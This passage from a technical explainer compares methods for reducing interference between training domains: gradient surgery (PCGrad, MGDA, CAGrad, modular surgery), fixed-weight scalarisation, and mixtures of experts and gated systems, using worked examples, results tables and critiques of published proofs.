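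With two domains, PCGrad changes the direction of the update only when the gradients have different lengths. If the second gradient in the example above is ten times as long, so that g₂ = (−6, 8), it dominates the plain sum, and a small step lowers the second domain's loss but raises the first's. PCGrad gives g₁ a weight of 7 and g₂ a weight of 1.06, so a small step lowers both losses. Surgery can repair this kind of damage, where one domain's gradient outweighs another's even though a step that helps both is available.

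Fixed weights can do the same here. If g₂ has a weight of 1, any weight between 6 and 16.7 on g₁ lowers both losses. But PCGrad finds suitable weights automatically and adjusts them as the gradients change.

Yu and colleagues also derive conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one ordinary step. The curvature must be high, the step must be large enough for the ordinary update to overshoot, and the cosine must satisfy

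c ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²).

"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" calls the combination of conflict, unequal lengths and high curvature the "tragic triad". For gradients of lengths 1 and 10, the paper's guarantee requires a cosine of c ≤ −0.198, which many conflicts could meet. For equal lengths it requires c ≤ −1, so it covers only exactly opposed gradients.

### What happens to a true contradiction

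In the counting example, suppose a predictor that uses only the latest token gives 42 a probability of 0.7 and 40 a probability of 0.3. The two domains' gradients, (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.7), are then exactly opposed, so removing the conflicting part removes everything:

(−0.3, 0.3) + (3/7)(0.7, −0.7) = (0, 0).

Domain B's gradient disappears in the same way, so the update is zero. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data would continue to the even split, lowering the average loss from 0.780 to 0.693 nats. PCGrad stops at 0.7 and 0.3, and it would also stop at 0.9 and 0.1. Where it stops depends on where training first reached a split between the two candidates.

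This behaviour agrees with Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem. For convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the total loss or at a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They argue that the second outcome is unlikely in practice because each batch is a random sample, so the measured gradients are rarely exactly opposed.

The counting example supports this argument for small batches. Suppose the predictor has a separate set of scores for each of the 100 tokens. Two small batches then contain mostly different tokens. Gradients for different tokens affect different weights and don't conflict, so PCGrad takes nearly the ordinary step. If each token appears m times on average in each domain's batch, the cosine c is about −m/(m + 1), and the drift towards the even split slows to 1 − |c|, or about 1/(m + 1), of its normal speed. With nine appearances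 per token, that is about a tenth.

Even with ideal batches, surgery could only choose among the splits, and no split makes both domains' predictions accurate.

### What MGDA and CAGrad solve

Two other methods choose the update by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches all weighted averages of the gradients for the shortest one:

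minimise |Σ α_i g_i|, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1.

The shortest weighted average of the domains' gradients never points against any of them. If its length is zero, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops. Every split in the counting example is such a point, so MGDA also stops at 0.7 and 0.3.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, criticised both earlier methods for ending at an arbitrary compromise. Their method, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for the update d that does most for the worst-off domain:

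maximise min_i (g_i · d), subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c₀|g₀|.

CAGrad has a constant, c₀, which the developer chooses. When c₀ is 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c₀ grows very large, its direction approaches that of MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss for any c₀ below 1. At the 0.7/0.3 split, its update is 1 − c₀ times the average gradient, so with c₀ = 0.5 it moves towards the even split at half the speed of ordinary gradient descent.

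The methods differ more when the gradients have unequal lengths. The table compares them for g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−6, 8). The last two columns show how fast each domain's loss falls for a very small step, and a negative number means the loss rises. The updates have different lengths, so only the signs and the ratios within a row are comparable across methods.

| Method | Weight on g₁ | Weight on g₂ | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
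|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 47 |
| PCGrad | 7 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 64 |
| PCGrad, normalised | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| MGDA | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CAGrad, c₀ = 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 32.9 |
| Fixed weights 10 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

PCGrad protects the first domain but still improves the second 100 times as much, the square of the ratio between the gradients' lengths. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, proves this quadratic dependence and proposes the normalised version, which makes the dependence linear by scaling both projected gradients to the same length before adding them. MGDA improves both domains equally. CAGrad with this setting removes most, but not all, of the harm to the first domain.

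### The dispute over fixed weights, 2020 to 2023

All of these updates are weighted sums of the domains' gradients, so fixed weights might work as well. Training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses is called scalarisation. Drawing a larger share of each batch from one domain has the same effect, on average, as giving that domain's loss a larger weight.

The original papers reported clear gains from surgery. Yu and colleagues trained simulated robots on sets of 10 and 50 manipulation tasks. With PCGrad, a joint network solved all 10 tasks in the small set and about 70% of the large one, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half of each. Separate networks eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the small set and 15 million more on the large one. On an image benchmark divided into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate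 networks. Liu and colleagues later reported that CAGrad did better than the earlier methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

Two groups challenged these results in 2022. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested a baseline that adds up the losses with equal weights and uses standard techniques from single-task training, such as stopping early and randomly switching off parts of the network. No specialised method consistently beat this baseline in image classification or reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods mainly reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. They also point out that several of the original papers, including the one on PCGrad, reported scores on validation data, which developers also use for tuning.

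Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the task weights instead. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varied the share of French from 10% to 90%, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other to get a curve of the best trade-offs that fixed weights achieved. The results for PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all fell on this curve. In most runs the weights these methods calculated barely changed during training, so in effect they were using fixed weights too.

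When Romanian replaced Chinese, gradient surgery did worse than tuned weights. Romanian had only 610,320 training examples, against French's 40.9 million, so overfitting mattered. Weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialised methods ended up near equal weights, which generalised much less well.

Xin and colleagues also considered using surgery's extra computation to train a deeper model instead. Computing a separate gradient for each language slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. At about the slower speed, a developer could train a model four times as deep, with 187 million weights instead of 120 million. The deeper model improved the whole trade-off curve, which surgery had not done.

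They found that coarse learning-rate searches are one likely reason for the earlier disagreement. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of starting point changed the results six to seven times as much as repeating a run with a new random seed. A new method can therefore seem significantly better than a baseline when the only difference is a luckier learning rate.

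In theory, fixed weights can fall short. Suppose a network is too small to serve two domains fully and has only three useful settings, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is Pareto optimal, but minimizing a fixed weighted sum of the losses never leads to it. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while the better of the first two settings has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

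Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that scalarisation, which minimises a fixed weighted sum of the task losses, cannot always reach a balanced compromise between tasks. They studied very simple networks, linear ones with a shared layer of q units and k regression tasks. If q is at least k, one setting of the network is best for every task, and any positive weights find it. If q is smaller, the attainable results can form several surfaces that meet in a valley, and no fixed weights can reach a balanced compromise at the bottom. In their experiments on a real dataset, specialised methods found balanced solutions that scalarisation missed.

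Hu and colleagues also propose a remedy that keeps fixed weights and chooses randomly between trained solutions. In the three-setting example, choosing the first two settings equally often gives an average loss of 0.5 on each domain, better than the compromise that fixed weights could not find.

Gaps of this kind come from limited capacity. They don't arise for a single input in the counting example, where weights of λ and 1 − λ produce a split in the same proportions, so fixed weights can reach every compromise. Xin and colleagues note that for convex losses, no method can beat well-chosen weights once training has converged.

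### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Well-chosen fixed weights still do better in newer comparisons, but finding them takes a lot of computation. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on three computer-vision datasets, two of street scenes (NuScenes and CityScapes) and one of indoor scenes (NYUv2). The table shows the average percentage loss in performance relative to separate networks for each task, so a negative number means the joint network did better.

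| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| FairGrad, a newer gradient method | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
| AutoScale | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

The best fixed weights performed best on all three datasets, and PCGrad did worse than equal weights on the largest, NuScenes. But picking the best of 20 attempts favours the fixed weights, and the 20 runs together took about 8 to 12 times as long as one run with PCGrad. FairGrad came close to the best fixed weights on two datasets in a single run.

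Yang and colleagues' method, AutoScale, estimates good weights during the first fifth of training and then keeps them fixed. The version in the table chooses weights that make the gradients as similar in length, and as close to perpendicular, as rescaling allows. Yang and colleagues compared 19 sets of fixed weights on CityScapes and found that the better sets gave the tasks gradients of more similar length. Length also matters for PCGrad. With two domains, it changes the direction of the update only if the gradients differ in length. With three tasks, as in CityScapes, differences between the pairwise cosines can also change the direction.

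PCGrad does almost nothing when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.01, it makes the step 1% longer. *PiKE*'s measurements suggest that gradients are usually nearly perpendicular in pretraining. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) describes the same situation in a model that both interprets and produces images. In that model, PCGrad was nearly the same as plain joint training and did not correct the imbalance between the two gradients. Scores for how well the produced images matched their descriptions differed by less than 0.2 across all the methods.

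*ACE-SQL* (2026) makes a case for gradient surgery. It describes a language model that learns by reinforcement learning both to select the relevant columns of a database and to write the query. The gradients for the two tasks conflicted often throughout training. Adding them directly could make the model worse at both tasks, and the developers used PCGrad to stabilise training. They measured conflict by counting how often the cosine between the gradients was negative, which doesn't show how strong the conflict was.

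Splitting the tasks among several networks can help where gradient surgery doesn't. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026), one joint network had a loss of 4.20 on a forecasting dataset, and PCGrad lowered it only to 4.19. Dividing the tasks into four groups, each with its own joint model, lowered it to 3.89. Some of that gain may come from extra capacity, because four models have more weights in total than one. On a chemical dataset, PCGrad was worse than plain joint training.

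### Surgery within each module

Ordinary PCGrad treats all the weights as one vector, so it misses a conflict in one module when agreement in another outweighs it. A severe conflict in one module can also alter the gradients in all the others. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* proposes applying PCGrad's projection to each module separately, such as the attention block of one layer.

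Each module then has its own weights for combining the gradients, which no fixed weighting of the losses can reproduce. For a small enough step, the combined update still raises neither domain's loss, but training can stop too early. For example, a network might have two weights, each its own module, with gradients of (1, 1) for one domain and (−1, −2) for the other. The gradients are exactly opposed within each module, so the modular update is zero, although a small step in the direction (−1.5, 1) would lower both losses. Real modules have far more weights, so their gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed in every module.

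The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two language models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained both by reinforcement learning on 8,523 mathematics problems and 7,544 chat prompts, going through each set twice. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used a separate model to score the chat responses. The table shows the results for Qwen. The overall score also includes instruction following and general knowledge.

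| Training | Maths | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Mixed, no surgery | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Mixed, surgery on the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Mixed, surgery within modules | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Modular surgery scored 4.5 points higher overall than plain mixing. It came within 1.3 points of the maths specialist and beat the chat specialist by 2.7, although a chat specialist trained twice as long reached 50.7. For Llama, plain mixing scored 25.9 overall and modular surgery scored 30.2. Training on the two domains in sequence scored 27.9 or 21.5, depending on the order.

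Surgery on the whole gradient produced most of this gain, reaching 44.2 for Qwen and 30.1 for Llama. Applying it within modules added only 0.7 and 0.1 points. The gain in chat came mostly from one of three tests, AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Qwen scored 26.2 on it with plain mixing and 59.3 with modular surgery. Scores on the other two tests rose by only 1.2 and 3.5 points.

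A further experiment added 7,930 instruction-following prompts as a third domain. Llama scored 27.3 overall with plain mixing, 30.3 with surgery on the whole gradient and 32.6 with modular surgery. Qwen scored 44.6, 43.0 and 45.0, so modular surgery gained only 0.4 points over plain mixing. Qwen's chat score with plain mixing was 38.0 with two domains but 49.3 with three, slightly above modular surgery's 48.2, so the deficit that surgery had repaired largely disappeared without it. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the original deficit was chance.

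The researchers compared surgery with only a few sets of fixed weights. For plain mixing of maths and chat, they tried equal shares and 9-to-1 mixes in both directions. Even with 90% maths, the joint model did worse than the maths specialist. A finer search, like the one Xin and colleagues ran for translation, would be a stricter test.

The projections added only about 163 seconds to a run of about 30 hours. Storing a gradient for each domain takes extra memory, which the researchers spread over many processors. For unexplained reasons, leaving the normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden vectors, out of the surgery caused a large drop in performance in both domains, even though these layers contain very few of the weights.

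In later work, Lin and colleagues found modular surgery to be the strongest existing method they tried on a model with 30 billion parameters, but their own method scored 5.7% higher. At each step, their method gives one domain a larger weight and discourages the update from raising the probability of that domain's tokens where the previous step lowered it. This addresses damage between consecutive steps, which surgery can't detect because it compares gradients at a single point. The larger weight was essential, since the average score fell by 51.4% when all the domains had equal weights.

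Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, object to projection itself because projecting a domain's whole gradient can weaken its helpful parts along with its harmful ones. The gradient combines many pieces of reasoning, some of which help another domain while others interfere with it. Planning a solution, for instance, may be useful in both mathematics and code, while the syntax of a programming language is useful only in code.

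Yu, Luo and colleagues divide each response into segments and check, for pairs of segments, whether learning from one would raise or lower the loss on the other. Their method then reinforces the helpful pairs and contrasts them with the harmful ones. On ten benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, it scored more than 3.17 points higher on average than methods that only try to reduce interference. They say those methods usually fail to match single-domain training, which their own method beat by more than 1.05 points.

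## How does sending inputs to separate experts remove the conflict?

Gradient surgery adjusts how two domains update the weights they share. With separate experts, the domains no longer share those weights. Suppose domain A updates only expert 1 and domain B updates only expert 2. If we list the weights of both experts in one long vector, domain A's gradient is (g_A, 0) and domain B's is (0, g_B). Their inner product is

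g_A · 0 + 0 · g_B = 0,

so the cosine is zero whatever the two rules demand. In the counting example, expert 1 can raise the probability of 42 after 41 all the way to 1, because no example from domain B ever lowers it.

This zero is a stronger guarantee than the near-zero cosines between ordinary domains such as maths and question answering. In a shared network, a step on one domain can raise the other's loss through curvature even when the cosine is near zero. With separate experts, domain A's loss doesn't depend on the weights of domain B's expert, so a step of any size on domain B leaves the predictions of domain A's expert unchanged.

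The conflict moves from the experts to the router if the router can't tell the domains apart. Suppose both experts are perfect, but the router receives only the token 41. If it gives expert 1 a weight of w and expert 2 a weight of 1 − w, the system predicts 42 with probability w and 40 with probability 1 − w. The two domains' gradients on the router's two scores are then exactly opposed, and they are the same gradients that a single network has on the scores of 42 and 40. The router settles at an even split, with a loss of 0.693 nats.

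The router can give each domain its own expert if the input includes a cue that indicates the domain, such as a label or the previous token. A single network could also learn both rules with that cue, so the two designs need the same information but differ in how their weights have to store the rules.

### The 1991 mixture of local experts

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the best-known early version of this design in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They proposed it because, they wrote, a single network that learns different subtasks on different occasions generally suffers "strong interference effects that lead to slow learning and poor generalization". A developer who knows the subtasks in advance can train a separate expert on each, as in a speech system that Hampshire and Waibel described in 1989. Jacobs and colleagues wanted a system that would learn how to divide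 the task on its own.

Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend:

E = |d − Σ_i p_i o_i|²,

where d is the correct output, o_i is the output of expert i and p_i is the weight that the router gives it. Each expert then has to correct whatever error the others leave. When one expert changes, the targets of all the others change too, and many experts end up working on every example.

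Jacobs and colleagues instead required each expert to produce the whole answer. In the simplest version, the router picks one expert at random with probabilities p_i, and training minimises the expected error, Σ_i p_i |d − o_i|². This worked, but a different loss worked better:

E = −ln Σ_i p_i exp(−½|d − o_i|²).

Apart from a constant, this is the usual negative log-probability of the correct output. It treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the router's weights as the probabilities of drawing from each curve. The gradient on expert i's output is

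−h_i (d − o_i), where h_i = p_i exp(−½|d − o_i|²) / Σ_j p_j exp(−½|d − o_j|²).

The factor h_i is the expert's share of the credit for the example. It depends on the weight the router gave the expert and on how close the expert's output came to the target compared with the other experts' outputs. An expert that did much better than the rest receives nearly the whole update, and the rest hardly change.

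### A training step with two experts

Take a variant of the counting task in which domain A adds 2 and domain B subtracts 2, so the targets after 41 are 43 and 39. Two experts start with slightly different outputs, 41.5 and 40.5, and the router gives each a weight of one half. On the example from domain A, expert 1 is off by 1.5 and expert 2 by 2.5. Their shares of the credit are

h_1 = e^(−1.125) / (e^(−1.125) + e^(−3.125)) = 0.881 and h_2 = 0.119.

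The shares are reversed for the example from domain B. The table shows how strongly each example pulls expert 1's output up (positive) or down (negative). The pulls on expert 2 are the mirror image.

| Loss | Pull from A | Pull from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Loss with credit shares | 0.881 × 1.5 = +1.32 | 0.119 × (−2.5) = −0.30 | +1.02 |

Training on the expected error moves both experts towards 41, the average, which is wrong in both domains. The expert that fits an example better is adjusted less by it, because its error is smaller. If training uses credit shares instead, the small initial difference between the experts grows, and they settle very close to 43 and 39.

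The gradient on the router's score for expert i is p_i − h_i. Domain A's example gives −0.381 for expert 1, which raises that expert's score, and domain B's gives +0.381. If the router's only input is the token 41, these gradients cancel and the weights stay equal. The experts have specialised, but the router can't choose between them by domain. If the input also includes a domain label, the router can learn to favour expert 1 on domain A. That raises expert 1's share of the credit on domain A and lowers it on domain B, so each expert's specialisation strengthens the other's.

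Hinton's lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts* describe dividing examples either by their inputs alone or by the relationship between input and output. Contradictory domains require the second method, because grouping similar inputs would put both examples of 41 together. The credit shares depend on the correct output, so they take this relationship into account. The correct output is available only during training, so the router has to learn to predict the right expert from the input.

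The width of the bell curves also matters. With the original steps of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the targets 42 and 40 are too close together for the loss to separate them, and with equal weights both experts settle at 41. Narrower curves separate the targets. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) included the width as a constant in the loss and set it to 0.25.

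### How much came from the cue?

Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies of the voice as input. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers correctly. Single networks of roughly comparable size were just as accurate but learned more slowly, needing 2,209 or 2,435 passes through the data, compared with 1,124 or 1,083 for the mixtures. At first, all the experts moved towards the best compromise for one expert handling all four vowels. Then small differences between them grew and they moved apart, with only two or three still in use at the end.

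The follow-up by Nowlan and Hinton used ten vowels and varied the information given about the speaker. In the mixtures, the experts received only the two frequencies, and only the router received any speaker information. The single networks received both together. The table shows the percentage of errors on the training data.

| Input | Mixture | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Two frequencies only | 13.9 | 21.8 |
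| Plus man, woman or child | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Plus the speaker's frequency range | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| Plus both of these | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Plus the speaker's identity | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The same frequencies can belong to different vowels when different people speak, so this task contains contradictions that knowing the speaker helps resolve. Giving the single network the speaker's identity cut its error by 15.6 percentage points. Replacing that network with a mixture of experts cut the error by only another 1.6 points. In a typical run with identity as the cue, the router sent 84% of the men to one expert and 87% of the children to another, although nobody had labelled these groups.

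The mixture's largest advantage with a cue, 5.6% errors against 13.1% for a single network, was for a mixture trained differently. Nowlan and Hinton first trained three experts with one cue, then copied them and specialised the copies with the other cue, a procedure they found hard to imitate in a single network. The mixtures also generalised better to new speakers, with 15.1% errors against 23.3% when only the frequencies were available. The mixtures started with more weights, nearly 3,600 against just over 1,200 in one comparison, but often ended up using less than half of them.

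### Frozen experts behind a gate

The 1991 system trains its experts and gate together, so the gate's early mistakes still affect the experts' updates. Cortes and colleagues instead train each expert on its own domain, then freeze the experts and train only the gate, so no expert receives gradients from another domain.

The gate reads a complete sequence x and gives each expert k a weight g(x, k). For each sequence the weights add up to 1, and the system's probability for the sequence is

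π_g(x) = Σ_k g(x, k) π_k(x),

where π_k(x) is the probability from expert k. This does not yet guarantee a valid probability distribution. In the counting task, a perfect expert for either domain gives a probability of 0.01 to each of its 100 sequences. A gate that always picks the right expert therefore gives 0.01 to all 200 sequences, and the total is 2. Every sequence then appears to have a loss 0.693 nats lower than it should, because the gate used the finished sequence to choose the expert that had predicted it.

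Cortes and colleagues rule this out by requiring the total Z = Σ_x π_g(x) to equal 1. With two perfect counting experts, a gate that gives each expert half the weight on every sequence meets this requirement, but one that always picks the right expert does not.

Cortes and colleagues then look for the gate that does best on the least favourable mixture of domains. The gate minimises KL(p_λ ‖ π_g), while an adversary chooses the mixing weights λ to maximise it. This divergence is convex in λ, so it is always largest when the data come from a single domain. The adversary can therefore use the average Σ_k λ_k KL(p_k ‖ π_g) instead, which has the same worst case and is easier to optimise. They prove that the game has a solution.

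Training repeats three updates:

1. The adversary multiplies each domain's weight λ_k by e^(ηℓ_k), where ℓ_k is the current loss on that domain and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.2, a domain whose loss is 1 nat higher than the other's goes from a weight of 0.50 to 0.55.
2. A multiplier μ rises when the estimated total Z exceeds 1 and falls when it is below 1.
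3. The gate takes a gradient step to reduce the weighted loss plus μ(Z − 1).

The total runs over too many sequences to compute, so the algorithm estimates it by averaging π_g(x)/q(x) over each batch, where q is an equal mixture of the experts. In the counting task, this ratio is 1 for the gate with equal weights and 2 for the gate that always picks the right expert, so the estimate detects the violation.

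If the algorithm could adjust the gate's weights freely for every sequence, its distance from the best solution would shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The actual gate is a small transformer, and Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer applies. Their algorithm also departs from the theory in a way they don't discuss. They distinguish worst-case KL divergence from worst-case cross-entropy and choose KL divergence as the objective, but the adversary's update uses cross-entropy, which includes each domain's own entropy. A domain that is naturally hard to predict therefore gets extra weight even when the gate handles it perfectly. This doesn't matter for the two counting domains, because they have the same entropy.

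### A router that works token by token

A gate that needs the finished sequence can't choose the next token during generation. One solution is to pick an expert g at random, let it write a complete sequence x, and accept x with probability π_g(x)/Σ_k π_k(x). On average, this accepts one sequence in p, where p is the number of experts, so with 100 experts the system discards about 99% of the sequences it generates.

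Cortes and colleagues therefore use sequences from the gated system to train a causal router, which sees only the tokens so far. At each step it mixes the experts' next-token predictions:

π(next token | history) = Σ_k γ_k(history) π_k(next token | history).

The ideal weight γ_k is the posterior probability of expert k given the history. If the original gate gives each expert the same weight on every sequence, Bayes' rule updates the router's weights after each token:

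new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the expert gave to the latest token.

In the counting task, the second token reduces the wrong expert's weight to zero, so at every token the system matches the ideal single network that uses the history. The weighting rule doesn't require a trained router, but every expert must run on every token.

A causal router can exactly reproduce a gated system whose gate weights are constant, but it cannot reproduce every gated system. Consider sequences of one token with four possible values. Expert 1 gives the values probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and expert 2 gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. A gate can use expert 1 for the first and fourth values and expert 2 for the second and third, which produces 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to 1, so the gate is valid. A causal router must set its weights before it reads the token, so it always gives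 the first two values equal probabilities. Cortes and colleagues state that a causal router can reproduce any of their gated systems exactly, but their proof relies on the assumption that choosing an expert leaves that expert's predictions unchanged. This assumption fails when a gate reads the whole sequence, because the gate then also reweights the sequences within each expert.

### Does diversity hurt one system and help the other?

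The central theoretical claim of Cortes and colleagues is that differences between domains harm a single network but benefit a gated system. They prove an upper bound for the best gate that can read its input. Its first term is the same expression as their lower bound for fixed weights, with ε_k as the error of expert k. On any test mixture λ,

KL(p_λ ‖ π_g) ≤ ln Σ_k e^(ε_k) − overlap − JSD.

The overlap term measures the uncertainty about which expert a sequence came from. It is zero for experts that never produce the same sequence. For p identical experts it is ln p, which cancels the error added by having p experts and leaves the error of one.

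For a single network q, they use the Jensen-Shannon identity:

average KL from each domain to q = KL(p_λ ‖ q) + JSD.

The single network's formula gives the average divergence from the separate domains, while the gate's bound concerns the divergence from their mixture. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is added in the first and subtracted in the second. Because the two expressions measure different things, the opposite signs don't by themselves show that diversity is a penalty for the single network and a bonus for the gate, as the paper concludes.

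The gated system is also a probability distribution, so the identity applies to it as well. Adding the JSD to both sides of the gate's bound gives

average KL from each domain to π_g ≤ ln Σ_k e^(ε_k) − overlap,

and the supposed bonus disappears. Measured against the mixture instead, the single network has no JSD penalty either, and its divergence can be zero. The minus sign enters the theorem only in the last step of the proof, where Cortes and colleagues use the same identity to convert a bound on the average into a bound on the mixture.

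In the counting task, the two systems can be identical. The gate with equal weights gives each of the 200 sequences a probability of 0.005, and so does a single network that perfectly fits an even mixture. Whatever the test data, they have the same loss:

| Share of A in test data | JSD | KL from the test mixture | Average KL from each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
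| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The third column equals the gate's upper bound in every row.

If p domains have no sequences in common, any model has a KL divergence of at least ln p on its worst domain. Let m_k be the total probability that the model gives to the sequences of domain k. These totals can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 1/p or less. The model's best possible fit to that domain is the domain's own distribution scaled down by m_k. Its KL divergence there is then −ln m_k, which is at least ln p. This limit applies to single networks, gated systems and causal routers, and a single network that perfectly fits an equal mixture of the domains reaches it.

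This contradicts a stronger claim by Cortes and colleagues, that with non-overlapping domains the gate's worst-case divergence is at most the largest expert error. Two perfect counting experts have zero error, but the divergence on the worst domain is still at least 0.693 nats. The claim follows from their bound only when the test mixture is balanced, but the worst case is a single domain. A gate that reads the sequence may correct some of the experts' errors, but it can't remove the ln p term. The proof of the upper bound shows no benefit from reading the input, because it bounds the best gate's loss by the loss of a gate with constant weights.

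In a translation system, a prompt such as "Translate to French" identifies the domain completely. With two equally common target languages, the 0.693 nats are then the loss from predicting the prompt itself. If we count only the loss on the translation, this added loss is zero for a perfect router with perfect experts, and also for a single network that has learned to use the prompt.

Cortes and colleagues point out that a developer who can't run several experts can still use the game, by training one network on the adversary's final mixture instead of guessing the proportions. In the counting task that mixture is half and half, and a network that fits it has the same worst-case loss as the gate.

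### When gating equals retraining

Cortes and colleagues also prove that, for what they call linear families of models, combining separately trained experts gives the same result as training one model on the combined data:

best model for the mixture = Σ_k λ_k × (best model for domain k).

The gate in this theorem has constant weights, equal to the domains' shares of the data. Suppose each expert is a table of next-token frequencies for one domain, the two domains are the same size, and the token 41 is equally common in both. If 41 is always followed by 42 in domain A and by 40 in domain B, averaging the two tables gives 42 and 40 a frequency of one half each. Counting over the combined data gives the same frequencies, so separating the domains neither helps nor hurts.

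The proof requires that mixing two models from the family always produces another model in the family. Frequency tables meet this condition. Cortes and colleagues also list exponential families, a broad class that includes bell curves, but most of those families don't meet it. Suppose the outputs in two equally common domains follow bell curves centred at −3 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and each model is a single bell curve of that width. Retraining on the combined data gives a curve centred at 0, with a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from each domain. Mixing the two original curves instead gives an average KL divergence of at most 0.693 nats. The retrained model is at least 3.8 nats worse because of limited capacity, since one bell curve can't represent two peaks.

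### What is easier to learn

If both systems can represent the mixture, any advantage of separate experts must come from training. The counting task shows why there might be one. A single network gives counting up and counting down equal probability until it learns to use the previous token. A specialist for counting up skips this stage because it needs only the latest token. In the system with experts, Bayes' rule can take the previous token into account without any training.

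*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) proves an advantage of this kind for a regression task. The inputs form several clusters, each scattered around its own centre, so an input's position is a clue to its cluster. The correct output for an input in cluster c is a function specific to that cluster plus a common function multiplied by a coefficient s_c. The coefficients add up to zero across the clusters, so with two clusters the common function might be added in one and subtracted in the other. When a network doesn't yet distinguish the clusters, the common function's contributions cancel on average, and the gradients from different clusters conflict.

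Kawata and colleagues prove that an ordinary network trained by stochastic gradient descent fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds. They measure difficulty by the information exponent, which is the order of the first non-zero term when a function is written as a sum of certain polynomials. A higher exponent generally means that gradient descent needs more examples, and the exponent is lower for each cluster separately than for the whole task. Random differences between the experts give some of them a slight early advantage on one cluster. The router learns to send that cluster to those experts, which then learn both the function specific to it and the function common to all clusters.

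This is a separation in learning, since the network fails to find the structure even though the cue is present. But the theorem applies to a carefully arranged procedure. The experts are two-layer networks, training has four phases, the experts' weights are reset to random values after the router has learned, and the routing rule changes halfway through. The theorem doesn't establish that a transformer trained on ordinary text would fail in the same way.

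Cortes and colleagues offer another reason to expect easier learning. They bound the gap between the gated system's loss on its training data and on new data, and this bound depends on the complexity of the small gate instead of the large experts. But it assumes the experts are already trained, so it leaves out the data needed to train them. It also contains a factor at least as large as the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that the experts give to any sequences. If the total losses on two 128-token texts differ by 50 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token, that factor exceeds 10²¹. For long texts, the bound is therefore too loose to give a useful estimate of how much data the gate needs.

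Separation can also make learning harder when training on one domain would help with another. Cortes and colleagues describe one expert trained on texts about cats and another on texts about dogs. Neither was trained on an article comparing the two, and a gate can only combine their existing predictions. Shuffling the documents wouldn't create such comparisons, though Cortes and colleagues suggest it might introduce them. A single network trained on both subjects can learn patterns that no weighting of the two frozen experts would produce, if its training data include comparisons or if it can work out how to make them.

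## Do separate experts beat one network in experiments?

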